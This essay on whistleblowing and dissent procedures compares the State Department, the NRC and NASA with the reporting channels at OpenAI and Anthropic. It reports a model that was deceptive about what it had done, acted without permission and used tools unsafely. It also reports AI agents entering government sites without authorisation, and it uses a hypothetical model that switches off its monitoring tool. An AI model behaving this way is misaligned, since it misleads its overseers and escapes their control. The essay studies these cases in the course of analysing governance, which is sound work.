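OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scrapping the release over safety concerns "that researchers raised during internal testing" (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

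Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, defended the decision in public. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but she told Zeff that it was also more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. She said it also pushed ahead without permission more often, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. In a statement quoted in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), she said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

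Of these cases, this one comes closest to the researcher's request to postpone Thursday's release. Staff found a fault, a named senior leader explained the evidence and supported a specific action, and the company took that action. The press reports also link the decision directly to staff concerns.

It is less clear how much resistance those staff had to overcome. The reports don't identify the researchers or whoever made the final decision. "Raised" could mean that they argued against a release their managers wanted, or that they reported poor test results and everyone agreed. The second would show that OpenAI's testing worked but reveal little about how the company treats objections its executives dislike.

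Other circumstances made the decision easier. OpenAI still had new products to sell. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the announcement. It had just paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. Releasing a more deceptive model that week would have been embarrassing as well as risky.

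The decision may also have done little to reassure OpenAI's safety staff, since the dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni followed within days.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The researchers' concern prevailed because OpenAI's leaders agreed with it. Under a different head of safety, or with a rival about to launch something better, OpenAI might have seen the same test results and released Astra 6.1 with a warning.

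### Anthropic's six-week delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a law to regulate advanced AI and described steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

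Here Amodei, who had authority over the company, endorsed both a concern and an action that changed Anthropic's own schedule. He wrote that "we" had decided to require a higher standard, and that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the decision. Security and alignment staff may well have asked for the extra time in private, but no public record connects the delay to staff objections. There is also no public evidence connecting it to the resignation of Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, the stage that Anthropic postponed.

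Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. The model's forecasts are very uncertain, with a wide range of possible results around the median. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect of this delay.

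On this estimate, postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days, or at most a little over an hour and a half for each day of postponement. The effect is small largely because Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its research. Its researchers can keep testing new methods in November and December, so the model they start training in January may be better than the one they would have started in November.

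Lifland thought that waiting periods would do more. Under such a rule, a company that has trained a more capable model must wait before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggested that a law could start with 60 to 90 days. The table gives the median delays that Lifland reported. The figures for waiting periods assume that companies apply them the whole time that AI is increasingly automating its own development.

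| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Under way at Anthropic | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | Experiment at Anthropic | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Proposed for legislation | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

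In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model separately. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days, because researchers could continue with the previous model, which is slightly worse. In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock concluded that his proposals would add far less time than that.

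Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things. A six-week delay can use up a good part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. Neither figure shows whether Anthropic uses the time well. If its engineers fix a security gap that could have let someone steal the weights, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days.

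### How much public agreement is worth

Critics have argued that leaders can agree with concerns in public while giving up little. Dave Karpf, a longtime analyst of technology executives' manifestos, accepted Amodei's point that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Olle Häggström, who wanted AI development to stop, had compared it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the 50 to 85.

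Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported, although other news may have contributed. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing Anthropic's original schedule, which the evaluators with employee-like access could check.

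The reply to these critics is that a public commitment makes later action easier and backing out harder. Another commenter on the same post, Jacob Young, argued that if Anthropic were using the delay as cover for racing ahead, someone inside would reveal it. His argument depends on employees being willing to speak up, and many of those interviewed in the studies of silence were not. Still, an employee can more easily make the case that the company has broken a published promise than that it is moving too fast.

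Schulman made a related argument when he signed the July statement. He hoped it would create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that the others know it too. A chief scientist who privately favours slowing down may stay quiet for fear of being alone, but has less reason to fear that once the chief scientists of several rival companies have signed the same statement.

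Amodei described another way public commitments spread. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own strategy, but it suggests that people whom several companies want to hire can influence executives who would ignore a memo.

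Anthropic's record since July gives the reply some support. Amodei signed a nonbinding statement, promised in September to admit outside evaluators, and reported in November that the evaluators had started work and that Anthropic had delayed a training run. Each step committed the company to more than the one before. But three steps by one company can't show that the early statements caused the later actions, because the Hugging Face intrusion and faster progress in AI also pushed Anthropic in the same direction.

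Public agreement is most useful to staff when leaders say what would count as a reason to act. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that it could not do so safely. An Anthropic researcher who already believes the company cannot develop AI safely can quote that sentence to her manager, but it doesn't specify what evidence would be enough or who would judge it. The January deadline is more useful because, if she thinks the weights are still poorly protected, she can say so before pretraining starts and ask her manager whether he agrees that it should wait.

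## Formal dissent procedures in government agencies

Formal dissent procedures are for staff whose leaders may disagree with their concerns, unlike OpenAI's leaders in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. A recorded disagreement follows a set path to a named recipient and must receive a reply, so it can move up without a manager's approval. In the United States, the State Department, NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, have well-developed versions of these procedures.

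### How the Dissent Channel began

In 1970, American diplomats wrote to Secretary of State William Rogers to oppose the invasion of Cambodia, and someone leaked the letter to the press. President Richard Nixon phoned a senior State Department official in the middle of the night and demanded that the department fire the signers. The department didn't fire them, but they came under intense pressure to keep quiet. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, put the number of signers at more than 50, while *The Foreign Service Journal* (2011) gives 20.

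The State Department was already reforming its management, and in February 1971 it gave officers the right to submit a dissenting statement. Two months later, staff at the consulate in Dhaka sent a telegram urging President Nixon to act against the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. Nixon did not change his policy, and his administration pressed Secretary of State William Rogers to reassign Archer Blood, the head of the consulate.

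The State Department's first instructions for dissenters, in November 1971, did not require anyone to act on a dissent. The chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers that brought new ideas to the Secretary, objected. The Forum, whose members expected to use the channel, wanted a designated office to give each dissent to a few senior officials and respond to its recommendations. When the department formally created the Dissent Channel in April 1972, it gave that job to its Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's in-house strategy office.

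### The channel's rules

The steps below come from *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of the State Department's rulebook, the Foreign Affairs Manual. A 2018 update kept the main steps.

1. An employee writes a message and labels it "Dissent Channel". It needs no clearance, and the employee may show it to a supervisor but does not have to.
2. If the employee works at an embassy and gives the message to the ambassador, the ambassador or a deputy must promptly authorise its transmission.
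3. The Policy Planning Staff immediately sends copies to the Secretary of State and a few other top officials.
4. The director of Policy Planning acknowledges the message within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days.

Under the rules, an ambassador's authorisation of a dissent message "does not imply concurrence with its views". Ambassadors must forward every message they receive, so when they relay one without endorsing it, their silence doesn't suggest that they doubt it.

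The State Department's Dissent Channel is only for disagreements about foreign policy. Complaints about fraud or mismanagement go to the department's inspector general. Employees who aren't American citizens can't use the channel, and neither can contractors. Policy Planning can reject messages that don't meet the criteria. Anyone who punishes an author or reveals the author's identity without permission faces discipline, up to dismissal. Supervisors may not mention a dissent negatively in a performance review.

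The chair of the Open Forum was supposed to approve every reply to confirm that the department had followed its own rules. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Interview of Salman Ahmed* (2024) records that the post was empty for years, according to Ahmed, who became director of Policy Planning in January 2021. He said his staff usually removed the names from a message, showed it to the officials responsible for the policy it criticised, and used their comments to draft a reply. By his account, Secretary of State Antony Blinken read every message in the dissenters' own words and approved every reply.

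The State Department also has a rule for when offices disagree over a proposal. The office in charge must send the other office's memorandum of dissent to the official who will make the decision, or the dissenting office can put its case to that official directly. This protects the dissenting office's wording in everyday business, but an employee whose own office disagrees with her would still need the Dissent Channel.

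### Messages on Syria, the travel ban and Kabul

Diplomats use the channel sparingly, sending an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a peak of 33 in 1977. Low use could mean that staff are afraid or that they are being heard elsewhere. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, from 1984, reported that the department had received only five messages the year before and that many officers said they feared using the channel. Alfred Atherton, then head of the Foreign Service, suggested that the decline might be a sign of success. Holzer, who later oversaw the channel, thought that most dissent should happen in ordinary memos and meetings.

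In 2016, 51 diplomats used the State Department's Dissent Channel to call for American military strikes against the Syrian government. The following year, nearly 1,000 employees endorsed a message opposing President Trump's ban on travel from seven Muslim-majority countries. They had gathered support online, which made the message hard to keep confidential. Both messages leaked, and neither appears to have changed policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017).

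The White House responded to the travel-ban dissent by warning that officials who disagreed with Trump should quit, according to a New York Times report cited in *Stifling Dissent* (2020). The department's ban on reprisals remained in force but could not prevent this public warning.

The Kabul message was more urgent. It was sent on 13 July 2021, as the United States was withdrawing its troops from Afghanistan, and its senders included staff at the American embassy in Kabul. The Wall Street Journal later reported that they had warned of rapid Taliban gains and the collapse of the Afghan security forces, and had recommended ways to speed up an evacuation. Ahmed made sure that Blinken, his two deputies and the under secretary for political affairs saw it within about a day. He then consulted the deputy secretary who handled embassy security and the envoy negotiating with the Taliban. The senders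 received a reply within seven days.

Even if Ahmed had taken the shorter of the two normal reply times, 30 working days, his answer would not have been due until 24 August, after the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August.

It is harder to tell what the message changed. President Biden had ordered the withdrawal in April, so the message came too late to influence that decision. Ahmed said the officials who read it agreed with much of it and were already doing some of what it recommended. It also prompted his office to study what a Taliban takeover would mean for diplomatic recognition and counter-terrorism. When investigators asked whether anyone had discussed changing the withdrawal date, he would answer only in a classified session. His account may be generous, since he was describing his own office's work.

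### Whether the channel only contains dissent

Critics argue that the State Department built the channel to stop leaks rather than to change policy. The Nation's *The History of the State Department’s Dissent Channel* quotes William Macomber, who led the 1970 reforms, as supporting the right to dissent but wanting to "keep it in the house". The article adds that few messages have directly affected the policies they opposed. The Congressional Research Service reached a similar conclusion from the messages that have become public. Its one exception was a 1992 message on Bosnia, which some credit with helping to bring about the 1995 Dayton peace accords. That message also leaked, so outside pressure may have contributed to the accords.

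But leaked messages are a poor sample because they tend to concern a president's most prominent decisions, which a memo from mid-level staff is least likely to reverse. Berndt and Holzer maintain that other messages have led the department to adjust policies, shift timetables and bring new people into discussions. Outsiders can't check this for recent messages, which are still classified. A freedom-of-information lawsuit made dozens of early messages and the department's replies public, according to History News Network's *Department of State’s Dissent Channel Revealed*.

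The State Department's Dissent Channel guarantees dissenters a reader and a reply but, as critics point out, gives them no power over the decision. The director of Policy Planning, who oversees the channel, works for the Secretary of State, who is usually responsible for the policy in dispute and may not want to reconsider it.

Confidentiality protects dissenters but also makes them easier for leaders to ignore. In March 2025, a group of officers sent a message opposing the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. The Foreign Service Journal's *Defending Development* (2026) reports that the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union that publishes the journal, gave ten of them an award for it. Andrea Capellán, who helped write the message, told the journal that the Secretary of State had publicly denied it existed. The journal credited the message with prompting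 questions from Congress, although another of its writers described the effort as apparently fruitless.

The channel still formally exists, and a 2026 State Department rule on employees' public statements exempts messages sent through it from official review. But new staff no longer hear about it in orientation, according to a New York Times report summarised in AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*. In April 2025 the State Department (2025) replaced its manual's descriptions of the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum with a note that they were under review. The union's president wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that dissent "is not welcome and can lead to retribution". Diplomats who believe this are unlikely to rely on a rule against reprisals.

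### Objecting to a draft or a decision at the NRC

The NRC expects employees to discuss disagreements with their immediate supervisor first. If that fails, they can use its non-concurrence process to object to a draft document, or its Differing Professional Opinion programme to challenge a position the agency has already adopted.

Many NRC documents need several employees' agreement before the agency issues them. An employee who will not agree files a non-concurrence by writing the reasons on a form. The supervisor adds comments, and the manager responsible for the document answers in writing, normally before issuing it. The form therefore records the supervisor's view alongside the employee's own words. On such a form, the manager in the opening example would have had to give an opinion or leave an obvious blank. An NRC chart shows that staff filed at most about 25 non-concurrences a year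 between 2007 and 2019.

The Differing Professional Opinion programme is more like an appeal court. Under the rules of the NRC (2015), employees and contractors can use it to challenge an established staff view, an agency practice or a management decision. The usual steps are:

1. The submitter sets out the disagreement in writing.
2. A senior manager, usually the director of the office concerned, appoints a review panel. It normally has three members, including one chosen from names the submitter has proposed.
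3. The panel agrees with the submitter on what the issues are, investigates them and reports to the director.
4. The director decides and gives the submitter written reasons.
5. The submitter can appeal to the agency's top career manager or, in offices that report directly to the commissioners, to the commissioners themselves.

An earlier version of the NRC rules set a 120-day time frame, with extensions for complex cases. The commissioners could step in if a submission appeared to point to an immediate danger to the public.

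A panel reviewing a dissent can find fault with the agency's reasoning. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) concerns a nuclear plant in Washington state that had shipped radioactive waste illegally. An employee argued that the agency had been wrong to accept the plant's review of how far the problem extended. The leader of the inspection team agreed in an interview with the panel that other failings had contributed to the shipment, and the panel found some of them described in the agency's own inspection report. The panel wrote that it "could not understand the rationale" for accepting the plant's review, and upheld the employee's point.

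Another case shows how slow the programme can be. On 6 October 2008, an employee challenged how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue, the risk that debris could block a reactor's emergency cooling pumps. On 4 November, Eric Leeds, the director of the office that regulates reactors, appointed three people to examine the challenge (Leeds, 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). Leeds sent his views on the employee's appeal on 9 July 2009, nine months after the original submission, according to an index of appeal papers released by the NRC (2010).

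Leeds's office oversaw the plants' work on this problem, so he appointed the people to review a process his staff helped run. The submitter can nominate a reviewer and appeal the decision, which reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

After a freedom-of-information request, the NRC released the employee's nine-page submission, the emails accepting it and the memo appointing the panel. Readers can compare the original objection with how managers interpreted it.

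The NRC (2023) later tried to speed up the programme. It introduced a rapid resolution process, revised its timeliness goals and added a meeting at the start of each appeal. It also allowed deputy directors to decide cases. That may save time, but a deputy is likely to be as close to the disputed decision as the director.

People inside and outside the NRC have repeatedly examined how it handles dissent. In 1989 the agency set up a panel that surveyed employees and interviewed people who had submitted opinions. Its Office of the Inspector General published an audit, *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, in 2000. The next year, the NRC appointed another panel, this time with a union representative. In a later review, NRC staff collected users' concerns about both procedures and turned the most common ones into recommendations. In 2018 an internal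 study examined reprisals against staff who raised concerns and whether fear of reprisals was discouraging others.

The programme was discussed again in June 2025, when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports nuclear power, brought together former commissioners, senior leaders and staff to talk about the agency's culture. One of the four sessions was partly about improving these two procedures. After more than 35 years, people who knew the NRC well still thought that putting the procedures in writing had not been enough, although an agency may also keep reviewing its procedures simply because it is conscientious.

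### NASA's joint statement of facts

NASA reformed its handling of dissent after the loss of Columbia. Its current procedure, Formal Dissent, is for substantive disagreement when someone considers a decision to be against NASA's best interests and the issue important enough for higher managers to review promptly. *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) notes that NASA called this a "Dissenting Opinion" until 2020. Ordinary disagreement remains informal unless the person asks for the formal process.

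The NASA procedure differs from the other two because the people who disagree have to prepare the case together.

1. The dissenter documents the disagreement and specifically requests the formal process. It must rest on a clear rationale, not "vague or unyielding opposition".
2. The two sides write down the facts they agree on.
3. Each side records its own position, its reasons and what it recommends.
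4. They present the case together to the next level of management, and managers at least one level above that also hear about it.
5. If the dissenter is still not satisfied, the case can continue upward, as far as the NASA Administrator.

The researcher in the opening example and the manager in charge of the release would have to agree in writing that the model switched off its monitoring tool in 6 of 200 runs. She would then recommend a two-week delay, and he would explain why he considered the risk acceptable. Neither could later give the executive a different number without the other noticing. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* adds that preparing the case together can settle a disagreement before it goes higher. If it doesn't, the next manager at least gets an orderly account of what is in dispute.

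A junior engineer may find this harder than sending a confidential message. She can't do it anonymously, and she has to negotiate the facts with someone who wants the opposite outcome and may be senior to her. Under pressure, she might concede a point that she would have kept in a confidential message. Her separate statement of position gives her some protection, because she can use it to explain what she thinks the agreed facts leave out.

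NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* describes the earlier version of the procedure, which allowed the two sides to present the same information orally in urgent cases, with every affected organisation in the room and advance notice to the manager two levels up.

### Who speaks for safety at NASA

NASA gives dissenters support from technical authorities, who are specialists outside the project in engineering, safety and mission assurance, or health and medicine. These specialists guide cases through the formal process. Their authority comes from the Administrator through a line of management separate from the project's, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. If a safety specialist and a project manager disagree, the dispute rises through both lines at once, so the project manager's boss cannot settle it alone.

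This separation depends partly on money, because a specialist who relies on a project's budget may hesitate to delay it. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records decisions to keep the existing arrangements for funding the technical authorities independently and to improve the dissent process.

The separation between engineering authority and project management is not complete. Under NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, some project managers had to agree to the appointment of the engineering authority on their own project. That person could also manage the project's systems engineering, as long as safeguards stopped anyone from reviewing their own work. Someone in that position might find it awkward to challenge a project manager they worked with every day.

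NASA's technical authorities can insist on a hearing, but the Administrator can overrule them. In June 2006, the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned part of the foam on its fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their case and decided to launch. The two officials did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely that July. Griffin knew who objected, why, and to what extent, and he took responsibility for the decision.

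Both officials held senior posts, so the episode is weak evidence of how the process works for a junior engineer. NASA does not appear to publish the number of formal dissents or their outcomes, which makes it hard to judge how often junior staff use the process.

### How the three procedures compare

| | Dissent Channel | NRC Differing Professional Opinion | NASA Formal Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
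| Original wording survives | Yes; the Secretary receives the full message | Yes; the panel receives the submission | Partly; both sides write the facts, but the dissenter writes her own position |
| Author can speak to the decision-maker | Sometimes, by invitation | Speaks to the panel; the decision-maker may be someone else | Yes, in a joint presentation |
| Reasoned reply required | Yes, normally within 30–60 working days | Yes, with a right of appeal | Yes; management records its decision, and the dissenter can go higher |
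| Record open to later inspection | Rarely; most messages stay secret for decades | Often; the agency can release the case file | Inside NASA, as part of the project's records |
| Recipient independent of the manager concerned | Independent of the author's supervisor, but not of the Secretary | Partly; the director concerned often appoints the panel and decides | Partly; technical authorities have their own line, but both lines end with the Administrator |

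The State Department's procedure is best at getting a junior employee's exact words to the top without a supervisor's help. The NRC's gives the employee the most thorough answer, because people with relevant expertise investigate the claims and the employee can contest the result. NASA's gives the decision-maker the clearest view of a dispute, because both sides are present and have already agreed on which facts they share. A company could combine these features, and AI companies' policies vary in how many they include.

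All three procedures are weakest on independence, because the Secretary, the commissioners and the Administrator lead the agencies whose decisions are in dispute. A dissenter can get past an obstructive supervisor, but not an agency head who has already decided. This matters less in technical disputes, where a panel or a technical authority can show that a calculation is wrong whatever the agency head prefers. It is a serious problem in disputes like the one over the travel ban, where the president had chosen the policy and the dissenters thought it was a bad one.

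The procedures also differ in whether the disputed decision takes effect while the dissenter waits. A diplomat's message does not suspend the policy it opposes, and an NRC panel normally reviews a position that is already in force. A reply in 60 working days or a panel report in 120 days would come too late for the researcher who objects to Thursday's release. NASA's oral presentation could take place on Wednesday, before the release. The NRC's non-concurrence process would suit her even better if the release required her signature, because the manager responsible would normally have to answer her in writing before the model could be released.

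## Reporting channels at AI companies and what the law requires

An employee at an AI company whose manager won't pass on a concern can usually take it to a compliance team or an anonymous hotline. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for such reports, and California requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous route. These channels work best when someone has broken a rule. A researcher who simply thinks a release is premature has fewer guarantees than an NRC employee who refuses to agree to a draft.

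### OpenAI

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published on 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), covers reports of misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering people's health or safety at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include unsafe model behaviour, emerging risks from new capabilities and gaps in the launch process.

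OpenAI would prefer that the researcher in the opening example discuss her AI safety concern with colleagues first, because judging such concerns takes a lot of context. But she can go to the Compliance team at any time, or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that Compliance manages. The line has been open since April 2024, according to OpenAI's (2026) announcement of the revised policy. OpenAI says it can't use the line's metadata to identify anyone, and Compliance can send questions to an anonymous reporter through the line.

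Compliance then asks specialists whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, with enough information. If so, it need not escalate the concern. Otherwise, it can take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

This is a good way to check a concern that a manager has relayed. If the executive in charge of the release had heard only about "some odd behaviour in testing", Compliance could find out that she had never seen the figure of 6 in 200, without having to decide whether the researcher was right. But OpenAI doesn't require the executive to answer the researcher, and the specialists Compliance consults may have helped make the decision.

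OpenAI also expects managers to "promptly escalate issues" through the appropriate routes. A manager could meet that expectation by forwarding a researcher's message with "Passing this along", since OpenAI doesn't ask managers to add their own view.

OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers much more than dismissal. It includes a pattern of deliberately isolating someone for raising a concern, similar to what many of the MBA students in the 2003 study feared. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so an employee who gets a poor review after speaking up may have to show that the review wasn't honest.

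### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Staff can report a possible breach of it under their own names or anonymously. One recipient is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff must also be able to report to at least one executive who doesn't work for that officer. This matters because the officer approves decisions to develop and release models, and may have approved the one being reported. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

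Anthropic says it will investigate reports promptly and document its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, including any that Anthropic couldn't substantiate. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly.

Anthropic published a separate, more detailed reporting policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, and that research partners seem to be able to use the channel too. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) posted a revised version with more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach before accusing anyone.

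The published policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published when AIWI wrote. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The researcher's request for a larger test would fit the forum best, but Anthropic's description doesn't identify anyone who has to respond to staff posts.

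| | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, AI safety concern | Anthropic, breach of its scaling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reply to the reporter | Acknowledgement within 2 business days and an update within 30 days, in normal circumstances | Notice that the review has ended, with no deadline | None promised in the scaling policy |
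| When the board hears | The Audit Committee may hear of serious allegations | When Compliance thinks it appropriate | Every quarter, and promptly for substantiated reports of material risk |

OpenAI is clearer than Anthropic about what it will tell an employee who reports a concern. But an OpenAI researcher can't count on directors hearing about her safety concern unless Compliance decides that they should. Anthropic's directors should hear about every report of a possible breach, though the company has no published deadline for answering the person who made it.

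### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft

Less is known about the other companies. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, asked developers about their whistleblowing policies, mostly through multiple-choice questions. Google DeepMind named Google's code of conduct as its public policy and said several internal policies also applied. xAI said it had a policy but kept it private.

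The two companies described very different channels. Google DeepMind said it accepted credible safety concerns even when nobody had broken a specific policy, as well as reports of pressure to suppress concerns and of misleading statements to outsiders. It allowed anonymous reports and had technical measures to protect the reporter's identity. xAI said its policy explicitly covered only breaches of laws and regulations. It also allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical protection for them.

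If Google DeepMind's answers are accurate, its reporting channel would accept the researcher's objection, and perhaps one like Turner's to the Pentagon contract. However, accepting a concern doesn't guarantee an answer. Hassabis accepted Turner's proposal for evaluation, but Turner never received a verdict.

Two companies said they had no deadlines for handling reports. Another said it acknowledged reports within 7 days, gave updates within 30 and gave a final outcome within 90. If it missed a deadline, the person who made the report could go to its leaders, its board or a regulator.

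The survey is less informative about independence. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose its strongest answer, that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. But AIWI couldn't tell from OpenAI's 2026 policy how independent the Compliance team was from the legal department, HR and the executives.

Meta says it has a whistleblowing policy but has not published it, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call that compares six developers. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, answered when Transformer asked whether they would publish their AI whistleblowing policies. Transformer also reported that Meta had enforced an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, from promoting her critical book about the company. Her case involved a book rather than an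 internal report, but it may still make Meta's staff wary of raising concerns. Microsoft appears in neither AIWI's comparison nor the Institute's published answers.

### A broken rule or a disputed judgement

A misconduct investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether anyone broke a rule. Many safety objections don't allege that anyone did.

| A broken rule | A disputed judgement |
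|---|---|
| The team skipped a test that the safety policy requires | The team ran the test on too few cases |
| An executive told the board that a review had taken place when it hadn't | The review took place, but the reviewers underestimated the danger |
| The company released a model without the required approval | The right person approved the release too soon |

The researcher's objection belongs in the right-hand column. An investigator could correctly find that everyone had followed the rules, and the company would still not know whether the model was likely to switch off its monitoring tool for customers. Closing the case could do harm if executives took "no violation found" to mean that the model was safe.

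OpenAI's earlier policy (OpenAI, 2024) sent concerns about launches and other business decisions to the teams responsible for the subject. An employee who thought a team was making a mistake could therefore have her complaint sent to that same team. The 2026 policy improves on this by giving safety concerns their own review through Compliance.

But staff who report misconduct still get better treatment than those who raise safety concerns. OpenAI says its review of an AI safety concern is not a formal investigation, and none of the deadlines for misconduct reports apply. This gives employees a reason to turn a disagreement into an accusation, much as some employees in Kassing's research did when they went over a supervisor's head. The researcher could allege that her colleagues had deliberately ignored a testing requirement, and expect an acknowledgement within two business days. But her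 colleagues would then become suspects, and they might be less willing to share their next worrying result with her.

Employees can also be unsure which process applies. OpenAI treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" among its examples of AI safety concerns. An employee may know that a required test didn't happen without knowing whether someone skipped it on purpose.

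A channel for reporting broken rules also covers fewer concerns when a company has fewer firm rules. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as public targets, not "hard commitments". Missing a goal would therefore not normally be a breach, although Anthropic has to discuss the failure in its next Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. An employee who thinks their decision was too optimistic may have no breach to report, even though the disagreement is serious.

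Every three to six months, Anthropic issues a Risk Report assessing the dangers of its models. Before approving each report, it asks staff for comments on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The comments go with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect directors. A criticism can therefore reach directors even if both executives reject it.

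Directors usually receive the comments only after the executives have approved the report. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. The scaling policy doesn't specify whether they see the comments in full or in summary, which would matter a lot to an employee whose criticism depends on details.

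### Sharing the advisers' reasoning with staff

An employee can't easily tell whether her concern reached the decision-maker intact unless she can see what the decision-maker received. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly addresses this by letting employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on the model's capabilities and safeguards, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information.

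The researcher could use such a summary to see whether the group knew about the six runs. If the summary didn't mention them, she could tell Compliance that the decision rested on incomplete information, which is what Compliance is supposed to look for. But she would have to know that a recommendation existed, request the summary and receive it before Thursday. A short summary might also leave out the six runs even if the group had discussed them.

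Anthropic has gone further by publishing criticism from its own staff. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act against people's intentions in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not negligible. Their colleagues Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report for the Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. Anthropic published their review along with one by METR, the outside evaluator.

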